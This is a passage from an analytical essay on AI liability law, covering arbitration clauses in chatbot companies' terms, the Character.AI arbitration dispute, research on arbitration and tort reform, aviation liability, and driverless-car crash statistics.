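The closest counterpart to Currie and MacLeod's doctor is a small clinic that uses a large developer's model. Under joint liability, an injured patient could collect all the damages from the developer, even if the clinic had ignored the instructions. Making each defendant pay only its own share would give the clinic more reason to be careful. But if the clinic is solvent and the developer is a start-up with no assets, the reform reduces what the clinic pays, and the developer still pays nothing.

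## Arbitration clauses

A deployer can lower its expected liability without new legislation by putting an arbitration clause in its customer contract. The arbitrator is often a retired judge. Courts can set aside an award for corruption, but generally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Most consumer arbitration clauses include a class-action waiver, in which the customer gives up the right to join other customers in a single suit.

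These terms are enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which makes agreements to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" except on grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud (Scalia 2011, quoting the act). California's courts had relied on that exception to strike down most class waivers in consumer contracts under the Discover Bank rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T after it charged them $30.22 in sales tax on their phones (Lexplug, *AT&T Mobility, LLC v. Concepcion*). In 2011 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the federal act overrides California's rule, so the state must enforce the arbitration agreement even if it requires customers to bring their complaints one at a time (SCOTUSblog, *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*).

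Arbitration clauses work through private contracts and leave negligence law and the rules on damages unchanged. Unlike a damages cap, which protects every defendant it covers, an arbitration clause protects only the company that wrote it, and only against people who agreed to it. A state can repeal a damages cap, but it has had little power over arbitration clauses since *Concepcion*. Congress can limit them, and in 2022 it let people who allege sexual assault or sexual harassment refuse to arbitrate.

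### What AI companies' terms provide

AI companies differ on whether to require arbitration. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 2026, require it, while Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 2025, send disputes to the ordinary courts in San Francisco. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, has had an arbitration clause since its public launch. The details in the table come from Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), which reviews Character.AI's August 2025 terms, and from court papers that quote earlier versions.

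| | OpenAI | Character.AI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where disputes go | Private arbitration | Private arbitration | Courts |
| Class-action waiver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to opt out of arbitration | 30 days | 30 days | Not needed |
| Who decides whether the clause is valid | San Francisco courts | The arbitrator (2023 and 2024 versions) | Not applicable |
| Many similar claims at once | Batches of up to 50 | Test cases first, from 75 claimants | Ordinary court rules |
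| Ceiling on liability | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or what the user paid, whichever is more | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more |
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission | 13 (16 in Europe) | 18 |

OpenAI and Character.AI both let users bring small claims in court. Character.AI also requires every claim within a year.

Anthropic's terms show that the $100 ceiling is separate from arbitration. If courts enforced the ceiling in injury cases, it would matter more than any cap a legislature has passed, because a deployer that owed $3 million for an injury would pay $100. Courts probably will not enforce it in the worst cases, because California law governs all three contracts and does not allow a party to limit its liability for wilful injury. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also apply the ceiling only as far as the law permits. It is less clear whether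 the ceiling is enforceable against an ordinary negligence claim for a physical injury, and under an arbitration clause that question may be decided by an arbitrator whose mistakes nobody can appeal.

Ride-hailing contracts cover physical injuries more directly. Uber's terms, which also matter to people who book driverless cars through its app, have required arbitration of personal injury claims from accidents. In 2024, in *McGinty v. Uber*, a New Jersey appeals court enforced those terms against a couple injured in a crash while riding in an Uber. Their daughter had accepted the updated terms on her mother's phone while ordering food.

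### How a clause weakens incentives

The effect is clearest when many people each lose a small amount. Suppose a travel company's chatbot gives wrong advice that costs 50,000 customers $200 each, or $10 million in total. If a class action has a 40% chance of success and the lawyer takes 25%, the lawyer's expected fee is $1 million, which more than covers the $400,000 cost of proving the case. The company expects to pay $4 million. If an arbitration clause bars class actions, each customer must decide whether $200 is worth the trouble of an individual claim. If one in a thousand customers claims and wins, the company pays $10,000, or 0.1% of the harm.

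Larger claims become harder to bring because victims can't share the cost of proof. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced a class waiver against merchants even though the expert evidence for one claim would have cost far more than any single merchant could win. In the earlier example, ten clients shared a $400,000 investigation, and at a 40% fee each claim was worth pursuing for an award of only $250,000. If the clients must arbitrate separately, and $100,000 of the cost is for a hearing that the lawyer has to repeat for each of them, the cost per client rises from $40,000 to $130,000 and the smallest award worth pursuing rises to $812,500.

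Character.AI's terms also make arbitration proceedings confidential. If one family's lawyer obtains test records showing that the company knew of a danger, the next family's lawyer may have to repeat the expense of finding them. Customers and journalists don't hear about the case either, so the company's reputation suffers less than it would from a public trial.

Arbitrators' decisions also set no precedent, and courts can't settle what reasonable care means for a chatbot in cases they never hear. An uncertain standard can by itself lead a company to take too much care, but a company with an arbitration clause also expects to pay less, so it is more likely to take too little.

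### When arbitration costs the company more

Defenders of arbitration reply that it gives people with small claims a way to pursue them. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, which opposes governing AI through lawsuits, calls for "accessible redress mechanisms" that settle common disputes without the cost of litigation. Under some assumptions, a cheaper procedure does increase expected liability.

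The deployer in the damages-cap example has accidents that do $250,000, $1 million or $5.5 million of harm. When a claim cost $400,000 to bring, lawyers took only the severe cases. The table shows the result if arbitration, with fewer documents to exchange and a shorter hearing, cuts that cost to $100,000. It assumes a 40% fee and calculates accidents as under strict liability.

| Procedure | Chance of winning | Smallest award worth pursuing | Share of harm the deployer expects to pay | Accidents a year |
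|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 40% | $2.5 million | 22% | 9.1 |
| Arbitration, same odds | 40% | $625,000 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Arbitration, worse odds | 20% | $1.25 million | 11% | 18.2 |

If victims are as likely to win in arbitration as in court, the $1 million cases become worth bringing and the deployer takes more care. The result reverses if the chance of winning in arbitration falls below about 26%. Exchanging fewer documents makes a claim cheaper, but the missing documents may be the ones a victim needs in a case about how a company tested its model. A passenger with a clear-cut crash claim could therefore do well in arbitration, while a family with a claim about chatbot design could do badly under the same rules.

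Mass arbitration has been a more visible problem for companies. To persuade courts that arbitration is fair, many companies promised to pay most of the arbitrators' fees. Lawyers then began filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, at a filing fee of $1,900 each, or about $9.5 million before any hearings. In 2022 a New York appeals court refused to relieve Uber of $91 million in fees for about 31,000 claims. Amazon, facing about 75,000 claims over its Echo devices, dropped its arbitration clause in 2021.

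A company that pays a $1,900 fee on a $200 claim pays far more than the harm, so mass arbitration can more than offset the effect of a class waiver. But the fee is a crude incentive because it is the same whether or not the company was negligent. Better precautions would help reduce the company's total fees by leaving fewer people with a grievance, but a lawyer who recruits clients through advertising can also raise the total with weak claims.

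Companies have since redrafted their arbitration clauses. When 25 or more people with similar claims and the same or similar lawyers file within 90 days, OpenAI groups the claims in batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. At DoorDash's price per filing, 5,000 claims would cost $190,000 instead of $9.5 million. But batching also restores some of the cost sharing that the class waiver took away. Fifty claimants who split a $400,000 cost of proof need awards of only $50,000 each. If dozens of users suffer a moderately serious injury, lawyers may still have a workable case under OpenAI's clause. Character.AI's test-case system helps claimants less if the others have to wait for the first results.

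### Who has agreed

An arbitration clause binds an adult user only if the user had fair notice of it. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send a subscriber's suit over automatic renewals to arbitration because Grok's sign-up page did not display its terms conspicuously enough. xAI had also failed to move a privacy suit to Texas for the same reason (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). Neither case concerned an injury, but the test for notice would be the same, and a company can pass it by redesigning its sign-up screen.

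In most states a minor's contract is valid until the minor cancels, or "disaffirms", it. The dispute is often over who decides whether the minor has done so. Many contracts give the arbitrator the power to rule on the arbitration clause itself. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025) describes *Williams v. Moon Active*, in which a minor had disaffirmed "all contracts" with a games company. The judge left the effect of that disaffirmance to the arbitrator, because the minor had not singled out the provision giving the arbitrator that power. OpenAI's terms leave enforceability to the courts, so if a child sued OpenAI, a judge should decide. A complaint filed in October 2026 argues that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors, who need only give a name, state that they are at least 13 and click "Continue", according to Bot Mutiny's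 *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026).

Courts sometimes enforce arbitration clauses against children. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, a 2026 case that the law firm Vedder recommends to companies as a guide, two parents and their daughter accused the gaming platform of secretly recording her. The court held that the daughter had not effectively disaffirmed the contract because she kept using the platform, and that her parents' role in setting up and supervising her accounts also supported binding her, the National Law Review reported. A Texas federal court likewise let parents bind their children in a dispute with a fencing association (Volker, *Arbitration in the Fifth*, 2026). But a California state judge refused to enforce Roblox's clause in a suit over child sexual exploitation, according to The Capitol Forum's *Judge Rules Roblox's Arbitration Agreement Unenforceable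 Under Federal Law* (2025). If the 2022 federal law on sexual assault and harassment also covers sexual messages that a chatbot generates, the consequences for companion apps would be large.

A parent whose child has died may have two claims. The first is the child's own claim, which survives the death, and an arbitration agreement that bound the child will usually bind whoever brings that claim. The second is a wrongful-death claim, which compensates the family for its own loss. The Texas Supreme Court has held that a worker's arbitration agreement also binds the family on the wrongful-death claim, because that claim depends on the one the worker would have had. The Illinois Supreme Court has held that the deceased's agreement does not bind the family on this claim. A family in Texas may therefore have to arbitrate a wrongful-death claim that a family in Illinois could take to court, even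 if both children used the same app.

Patients have usually agreed to arbitrate only if they, or someone acting for them, signed a form on admission. In one negligence case summarised by Haynes Boone, a nursing-home resident's brother had signed as the resident's health surrogate, and a federal appeals court asked Mississippi's highest court for help in deciding the case. Since 2019, federal rules have forbidden nursing homes in Medicare and Medicaid to make arbitration a condition of admission. If a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumour, the software vendor has no agreement with the patient and would have to rely on the hospital's, which courts don't always allow. When ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft on antitrust grounds, Microsoft argued that they were evading OpenAI's arbitration clause (Riley (2025), in *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). The judge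 did not let Microsoft force them into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi has not signed an arbitration agreement and can sue in court. So can the tenant burned in the earlier boiler example, because the landlord used the chatbot. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI reportedly argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

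A billion people use AI, so many injured bystanders will have accounts of their own. OpenAI's clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" its services, which read literally could include harm from someone else's conversation. Disney made a similar argument in 2024 against a man whose wife died after a meal at a restaurant at its Florida resort. It claimed that he had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for its streaming service, and dropped the argument only after public criticism.

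Governments are not bound by their citizens' contracts. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and no clause in its terms of use can send those suits to arbitration.

### Character.AI's attempt in Texas

The fullest record of an AI company using its arbitration clause in an injury case comes from Texas. Two families sued Character.AI, its founders and Google there in December 2024 over harm to a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. In March 2025, Character.AI asked the court to send each child's claims to a separate arbitration. The motion is attached to *Testimony of A.F.* (A.F., 2025), the boy's mother's statement to the Senate.

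The company argued that the boy had ticked a box accepting the terms in 2023 and that the girl had clicked past a notice in 2024. It said the children's agreements governed because the parents were suing only as the children's representatives. It also argued that an arbitrator should decide whether a child could cancel the agreements, but that if the judge did decide, the children had lost the right to cancel by continuing to use the app. It cited the complaint's statement that the boy would return to the app at the first chance. The families described that behaviour as addiction, so under the company's argument, more compulsive use would make the contract harder for a child to cancel.

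Google and the founders also asked for arbitration, although the contract is between the user and Character.AI (MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025)). The parents argued that a "buried" clause could not bind children, but said they had no practical choice except to let an arbitrator decide whether it was enforceable (MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025)). A.F. told the Senate that the company had made it clear the family would face years of appeals if they did not go to arbitration. That threat, if the company made it, had a basis in law, because a 2023 Supreme Court decision requires a trial court to pause a case while a company appeals a refusal to order arbitration. She also said that the company refused to take part once the family had filed for arbitration.

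The arbitrator found that the clause did not cover one child's claims, and a magistrate judge let that child's case resume in court in October 2025 (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). Less than three months later, Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle several families' suits (Fortune, 2026). The clause did not keep the child's claims out of court, but it delayed them by seven months. A company can benefit from such a delay even if it ultimately fails to enforce the clause, because a lawyer on a contingency fee earns nothing in the meantime.

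### Passengers and pedestrians

An arbitration clause lowers a company's expected liability to users but not to bystanders, so it can change which precautions the company takes as well as how many. Suppose half of the harm from accidents in the running example falls on a robotaxi's passengers and half on people outside it. With full liability to both groups, the operator spends $7.82 million a year and has one accident of each kind. Now suppose an arbitration clause cuts the amount the operator expects to pay passengers to a quarter of their harm.

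| Liability and type of precaution | Yearly spending | Passenger accidents | Bystander accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability to both groups | $7.82 million | 1 | 1 |
| Clause, separate precautions for each group | $6.44 million | 4 | 1 |
| Clause, every precaution protects both groups | $6.88 million | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If each precaution protects only one group, as seat-belt checks protect passengers, the operator spends less on protecting passengers and bystanders are unaffected. If every precaution protects both groups, as better braking does, bystanders become less safe because of a contract they never agreed to, while passengers are safer than in the second row because bystanders can still sue. In practice, precautions are a mix of these two kinds.

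A companion app has few bystanders, so its arbitration clause covers nearly all the harm it is likely to do, and outsiders' lawsuits don't replace the ones the clause keeps out of court. Market pressure could replace them, since passengers and users, unlike pedestrians, can leave a company that hurts them. But they would have to know what they had signed and know about the injuries, which confidential proceedings make harder. Birhane (2026), who analysed the terms of six generative AI services from a European consumer's standpoint, notes that people do not really understand terms of use.

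### What researchers have measured

The largest body of data on consumer arbitration is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015), which examined products such as credit cards, payday loans and bank accounts. Fewer than 7% of the surveyed customers who had an arbitration clause realised that they could not sue in court. Across six national markets, the main arbitration provider received about 600 cases a year, of which only about 25 were consumers' claims for $1,000 or less. Arbitrators awarded consumers relief on their own claims in 32 of the cases filed in 2010 and 2011, for a total of $172,433. By comparison, about 420 federal class settlements over five years were worth $2.7 billion, including lawyers' fees, and covered about 160 million eligible customers.

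Critics of the study replied that class members got only about $32 each where the bureau could count payments, while the average winner in arbitration got nearly $5,400. That is a fair point about compensation, but deterrence depends on the total the company pays, which was far larger in the class settlements. The totals don't measure the effect of the clauses, because the class settlements and the arbitrations involved different disputes, and most arbitrations ended in settlements or other outcomes that the bureau could not see. The bureau also looked for the savings from these clauses that companies are supposed to pass on to customers. When several card issuers dropped their clauses under a legal settlement, it found no significant sign that they raised their prices compared with other issuers.

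Research on employment also suggests that arbitration clauses deter claims. *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (Estlund 2018) compared the number of claims that workers bring to arbitration with the number expected if they claimed as often as workers who can sue. It estimated that more than 98% of the expected claims were missing. If a clause removed 98% of the claims against the deployer that expected to pay a fifth of the harm, its share would fall to 0.4%, and in the running example it would spend nothing on precaution. The comparison is rough, because workers with clauses may differ from those without them, and some settle before filing. A dispute over unpaid wages is also much easier to abandon than a claim for a child's death.

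Workers whose cases reach a decision tend to get less in arbitration than in court. Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, found that employees won 21% of the cases that arbitrators decided, with a median award of $36,500. Earlier figures for discrimination trials in federal court were 36% and about $176,000. Arbitration took about a year and the trials about two. Judges dismiss many weak cases before trial, which probably explains some of the gap in win rates. Egan, Matvos and Seru avoided part of this problem in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* by studying about 9,000 disputes between investors and brokerage firms, where arbitration is the rule for everyone. Both sides strike names from a random list of arbitrators. Arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were 40% more likely to be chosen, apparently because the firms knew the records and the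 customers did not. An AI company that arbitrates often would have the same advantage over a family that arbitrates once.

All four studies concern claims, awards or prices. None measured whether companies with arbitration clauses took less care or injured more people, a link that the hospital studies at least tried to test for damages caps. *Concepcion* changed the law only in states that had refused to enforce class waivers, but a difference-in-differences comparison of those states with the rest would miss any change in large companies' precautions. These companies write one contract and design one product for the whole country, so the change would appear in both groups of states at once.

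## When lower liability leads to fewer accidents

The running example assumes that the deployer sells the same amount at the same price however much it expects to pay in damages, and that nobody else can prevent its accidents. The argument for reform is strongest when these assumptions are false. If a product makes people safer, liability that raises its price or drives its makers out of business can cause accidents. If victims can protect themselves, the prospect of compensation gives them less reason to do so.

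### Prices, suppliers and victims

A company that expects to pay damages to its customers adds the cost to its price, so each customer in effect buys insurance along with the product. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, argue that this insurance is poor value. By the estimates they cite, administration and legal fees consume up to 54% of the money in the tort system, and only 22% compensates victims for economic losses. The rest pays for pain and distress, which people rarely insure against when they have the choice. If liability adds $20 to the price of a child's car seat, parents as a group get back about $9, less than half of it for financial losses. The other $11 works like a tax on car seats, so some parents will keep using an old one.

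A lower price prevents accidents only if the product replaces something more dangerous, liability makes up a noticeable part of the price, and buyers respond to the difference. Who gets hurt also matters. When delivery vans hit strangers, liability raises the delivery charge so that customers pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people, and fewer deliveries may be the right result.

Liability can also remove a product from the market. If insurers can't predict awards, they may charge more than a supplier can afford or refuse to cover it. Rubin and Shepherd cite a study by Kessler, Sage and Becker in which reforms that directly limited awards increased the growth in emergency doctors by about 11.5%. With more emergency doctors, fewer accidents should end in death. This argument applies only to suppliers that are close to leaving the market or would enter if liability were lower.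 A profitable company that would stay either way keeps the savings or lowers its price.

Victims take more care when they expect to recover less of a loss. Someone who expects to recover a share s of a loss L gains only (1 − s)L by avoiding it. Suppose a $1,000 inspection of a private plane lowers the chance of a $500,000 loss by 0.4 percentage points, so the inspection prevents $2,000 in expected losses. An owner who expects to recover 60% of any loss gains only $800 from the inspection and skips it, while an owner who can't recover anything gains the full $2,000 and pays for it.

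Lower liability can make victims more careful only if they have useful precautions available and know that they have lost the right to compensation. Losing that money must also affect how careful they are, which is doubtful when the accident could kill them anyway. Because the same reform gives the company less reason to be careful, accidents fall only if the victims' extra care prevents more of them than the company's reduced care causes.

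### Rubin and Shepherd's estimate of lives saved

Rubin and Shepherd tested the overall effect of tort reform on accidental deaths in every state from 1981 to 2000. They left out motor-vehicle deaths, which made up about half of all accidental deaths. Falls caused 22% of the remaining deaths and poisonings 17%, followed by drownings, suffocations and fires. They estimated the effects of eight reforms together, controlling for permanent differences between states, national changes from year to year, and factors such as income, age, alcohol consumption and hospital beds.

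Six of the reforms had a statistically significant effect, although the result for telling juries about insurance payments was borderline. The table gives the main estimates and the results when each state also has its own trend in deaths. (Prejudgment interest is interest on the victim's loss for the time before the court's decision.)

| Reform | Change in deaths | Total over the period | Change with state trends |
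|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | 5,242 fewer | −2.2% (borderline) |
| Higher standard of proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | 11,798 fewer | +0.9% (not significant) |
| Product liability reform | −3.8% | 16,841 fewer | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Limits on prejudgment interest | −4.9% | 9,060 fewer | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Insurance payments subtracted from the award | +4.7% | 14,160 more | +3.6% |
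| Jury may hear about insurance payments | +2.4% | 4,468 more | −1.2% (not significant) |

The main estimates add up to about 24,000 fewer deaths. Lower caps were also associated with larger reductions, at roughly 0.6% fewer deaths for each $100,000 cut from the cap. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that collateral-source reform was the exception because it can leave an injurer owing nothing, while the other reforms only reduce the payment.

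The total of 24,000 fewer deaths depends heavily on leaving out state trends. If the estimates in the last column are applied to the same deaths, the six reforms together are associated with nearly 7,000 more deaths, and the margin of error includes no change. Only the increase after insurance offsets remains clearly significant.

If a reform's effect builds up slowly, a state trend can absorb part of it and make the reform look weaker than it was. But without the trends, some reforms seem to change death rates two years before they take effect, which is why Carvell and colleagues include them. Even the result for offsets is somewhat uncertain. In one of Rubin and Shepherd's checks, deaths fell by almost 5% two years before states adopted an offset, so part of the later rise may have been a rebound.

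Carvell and colleagues also separated out drug overdoses, which rose quickly in the 1990s. They estimated that caps on noneconomic damages changed accidental deaths by −0.3%, plus or minus about 2.4 percentage points. That range excludes Rubin and Shepherd's main estimate, but not their smaller one, which accounts for state trends. Collateral-source reform was associated with about 4.5% more deaths, close to the earlier result. This increase was significant only among people 65 and over, and it disappeared after four or five years.

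The results for motor vehicles complicate the picture further. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) estimated that the reforms of 1980 to 2000 led to about 7,500 more road deaths. Insurance offsets were associated with fewer road deaths but more deaths from other accidents. A higher standard of proof for punitive damages was associated with more road deaths but fewer deaths from other accidents. These differences may arise because drivers carry liability insurance, while most people don't think about insurance for accidents on their stairs, but no single account of how reform works predicts both sets of results.

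Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge that they cannot tell which mechanism is responsible. Prices are unlikely to explain differences between states, because companies set the prices of medicines and safety equipment nationally. A cap in Ohio might slightly lower the price of a smoke alarm, but it would do so in every state. Local services are a more likely explanation, but if caps saved lives by attracting emergency doctors, a cap that covered only malpractice should also have reduced deaths, and Carvell and colleagues found no such effect. The remaining possibility is that potential victims take more care, but it seems unlikely that elderly people would be more careful on the stairs because their state had capped damages for pain.

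### Small planes

Private aviation provides a cleaner test of how liability affects victims' care, because a federal law changed what owners and pilots could recover without changing the planes themselves. Small planes last for decades, and makers such as Cessna, Beech and Piper could be sued over every plane they had ever built. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. By then Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product-liability claims against makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old.

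A maker can do little about the design of a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a change in accidents among older planes should come from the people who own and fly them. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this to isolate the owners' response. They found that ending the maker's liability reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

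Helland and Tabarrok (2008) describe the method in a working paper with the same title, where their estimate was 11%. They followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and compared the change in accidents after 1994 among planes over 18 with the change among younger ones. They allowed for each plane's model, age, year of manufacture and type of use. In a second test, which covered only the years after the act, accidents fell by almost 12% as planes turned 18. When they pretended the law had passed in 1987, they found no effect, so older planes were not becoming safer for some other reason.

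After the act, owners and pilots retired more of their older planes and flew much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at crashes that investigators blamed on weather alone, since the pilots in those crashes should be fairly typical. Pilots of older planes were more likely after the act to wear seat belts, file flight plans and fly recently inspected planes.

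The estimate does not measure how much safer an hour of flying became, because part of the drop in accidents came from less flying. Flying less is also a loss to owners, though they presumably gave up the flights they valued least. In the working paper, nearly all of the reduction was in minor accidents. These made up only 12% of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost completely, which Helland and Tabarrok considered implausible. According to Tabarrok's post, the published version found that both minor and major accidents not involving mechanical failure declined. The evidence that pilots took more care is therefore stronger than any estimate of how many lives that saved.

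The study also does not measure how manufacturers responded to the act. A company that will owe nothing after 18 years has less reason to build a plane that stays safe for 40 years. The first planes built after the act did not turn 18 until 2012, nine years after the study's data end.

Cessna and Piper returned to the market soon after the act, which supports the argument about supply. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes an earlier 90% fall in sales of new planes to liability expenses, which rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Owners kept flying older planes, which the paper estimates raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The early 1980s also brought a deep recession, so liability may not explain the whole collapse in sales, but the example shows how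 liability for a new product can keep people using a more dangerous old one.

Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the act, although their members would lose the right to sue. They apparently valued having companies willing to make planes more than that right. Pilots are unusually well placed to make that judgement because they have training, detailed safety information and control over when and how they fly. Helland and Tabarrok warn that consumers of other products may not respond in the same way.

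### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the AI product that best fits the reformers' argument, because they replace human driving, which is dangerous. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95% lower, and the rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 93% lower. The figures exclude freeways, and Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

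The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, has checked the comparison independently. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while driverless-car companies had to report even small scrapes until the federal rules changed in June 2025. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the account of each driverless-car crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), almost the same as the company's own figure.

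The institute's results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes. The comparison includes only 64 driverless crashes and depends on the researchers' judgement about which ones to include. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* describes another study, which matched automated cars with similar human-driven ones. The automated cars had fewer accidents overall, but their accident rate was about five times the human rate at dawn and dusk and twice the human rate in turns. These problems are still unlikely to reverse Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, because that advantage is large.

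The same can't be said of other operators, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. A technology-neutral reform would protect all operators equally.

On Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77, so every 100 million miles that move from human drivers to its cars prevent about 310 injury crashes. Some robotaxi miles don't replace human driving, because some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home and the cars also drive empty between trips. Robotaxis still reduce injuries as long as more than 18% of their miles replace human driving (0.67 divided by 3.77). Any rule that delays them therefore leads to more injuries. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm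 than waiting years for much safer ones.

It is less clear that liability causes such a delay. If everyone pays for the accidents they cause, liability gives the safer car a cost advantage. Suppose human-driven taxis do 20 cents of harm per mile and robotaxis do 3.6 cents. With full liability, the robotaxi's accident bill is 16.4 cents a mile lower. A reform that halves what everyone pays cuts that advantage to 8.2 cents, which makes it harder for the safer car to win passengers on price. Insurance claims suggest the real advantage is large. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

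Liability puts the robotaxi at a disadvantage only if its company pays more than 5.6 times as much per injury crash as a human driver does. This is possible because many drivers have little insurance and no savings worth suing for, while a technology company can pay a large award in full. If human drivers paid for only a tenth of the harm they did, they would pay 2 cents a mile, less than the robotaxi's 3.6 cents. A damages cap could then narrow the gap, because it mostly affects large awards. Requiring drivers to carry more insurance would also narrow it, without reducing anyone's compensation.

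A lower price would also have to attract many passengers to make up for any loss of care. Imagine a city where people travel a billion miles a year by car, 100 million of them in robotaxis. At Waymo's rates, the city has 3,460 injury crashes a year. Suppose a reform halves the operator's expected liability and its accidents per mile double, as in the running example under strict liability. Robotaxi travel would have to grow by 28% to keep injury crashes from rising.

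The price is unlikely to fall far enough for that. In the running example, halving expected liability reduced the deployer's combined spending on precaution and damages by only 14%, from $9.82 million to $8.44 million, because the deployer had twice as many accidents to pay for. If those costs make up a tenth of the fare, the fare falls by 1.4%. Even if each 1% cut in the fare increased travel by 2%, robotaxi miles would grow by less than 3%, and the city would have about 60 more injury crashes a year.

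The result changes if full liability would keep robotaxis out of the city altogether. Without them, the city would have 3,770 injury crashes. With the reform and 100 million robotaxi miles, it would have 3,527, even at the doubled accident rate. The safety case for reform is therefore much stronger when full liability would prevent a service from operating than when it would only make the service a little more expensive.

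So far, liability has not kept Waymo out of its main markets. Its driverless travel in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 under the existing tort rules. An accident did more than liability to stop Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. Cruise settled with her for roughly $10 million, and California regulators fined it for not being fully truthful about the crash, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues attribute the shutdown to the loss of public confidence. If they are right, cutting liability could make crashes like this one more likely and so slow the spread of driverless cars.

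### AI systems without a dangerous alternative

The 18% threshold for robotaxis is an instance of a general condition. Wider use of a product reduces accidents only if the share of its use that replaces an older activity is greater than the product's accident rate divided by the older activity's. For a companion app whose users would otherwise watch television, which causes almost no injuries, that ratio is above one. Even if all of the app's use replaced television, a reform that helped it spread would increase injuries.

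Many products fall between a robotaxi and a companion app. A medical chatbot may help someone who has no doctor and would otherwise guess, but harm someone who uses it instead of making an appointment. If the chatbot is free, liability is more likely to change what it offers than its price, for example by leading the company to block questions about drug doses. Blocking those questions protects the second person but takes help away from the first, so the net effect depends on how many users of each kind there are.

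Users also differ in how well they can protect themselves. A business that uses an AI system for bookkeeping can have an accountant check the results, and it has more reason to do so if it can't recover its losses. A patient can't check a diagnostic program's reading of a scan. A cap on damages for distress is unlikely to make a teenager who has become dependent on a companion app use it more carefully.

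Even capable users can respond to a rule only if they know about it. Pilots' associations had campaigned for the aviation act, but few of the surveyed bank customers whose contracts had arbitration clauses knew what they had given up. In the boiler example, a landlord who knew that the chatbot company would owe nothing might call a gas engineer before relighting the boiler. The tenant has no such choice and may not even know that the landlord asked a chatbot.

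## Lawsuits against AI deployers and the safety changes that followed

If liability makes AI companies more careful, the effect should be easiest to see at companies that have already faced serious claims. Families have sued the makers of two chatbots over suicides and other deaths. A Florida jury has found Tesla partly to blame for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, and Cruise has paid the pedestrian its driverless taxi dragged. All four companies changed their products, and the dates of the changes are some evidence of why.

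### Character.AI

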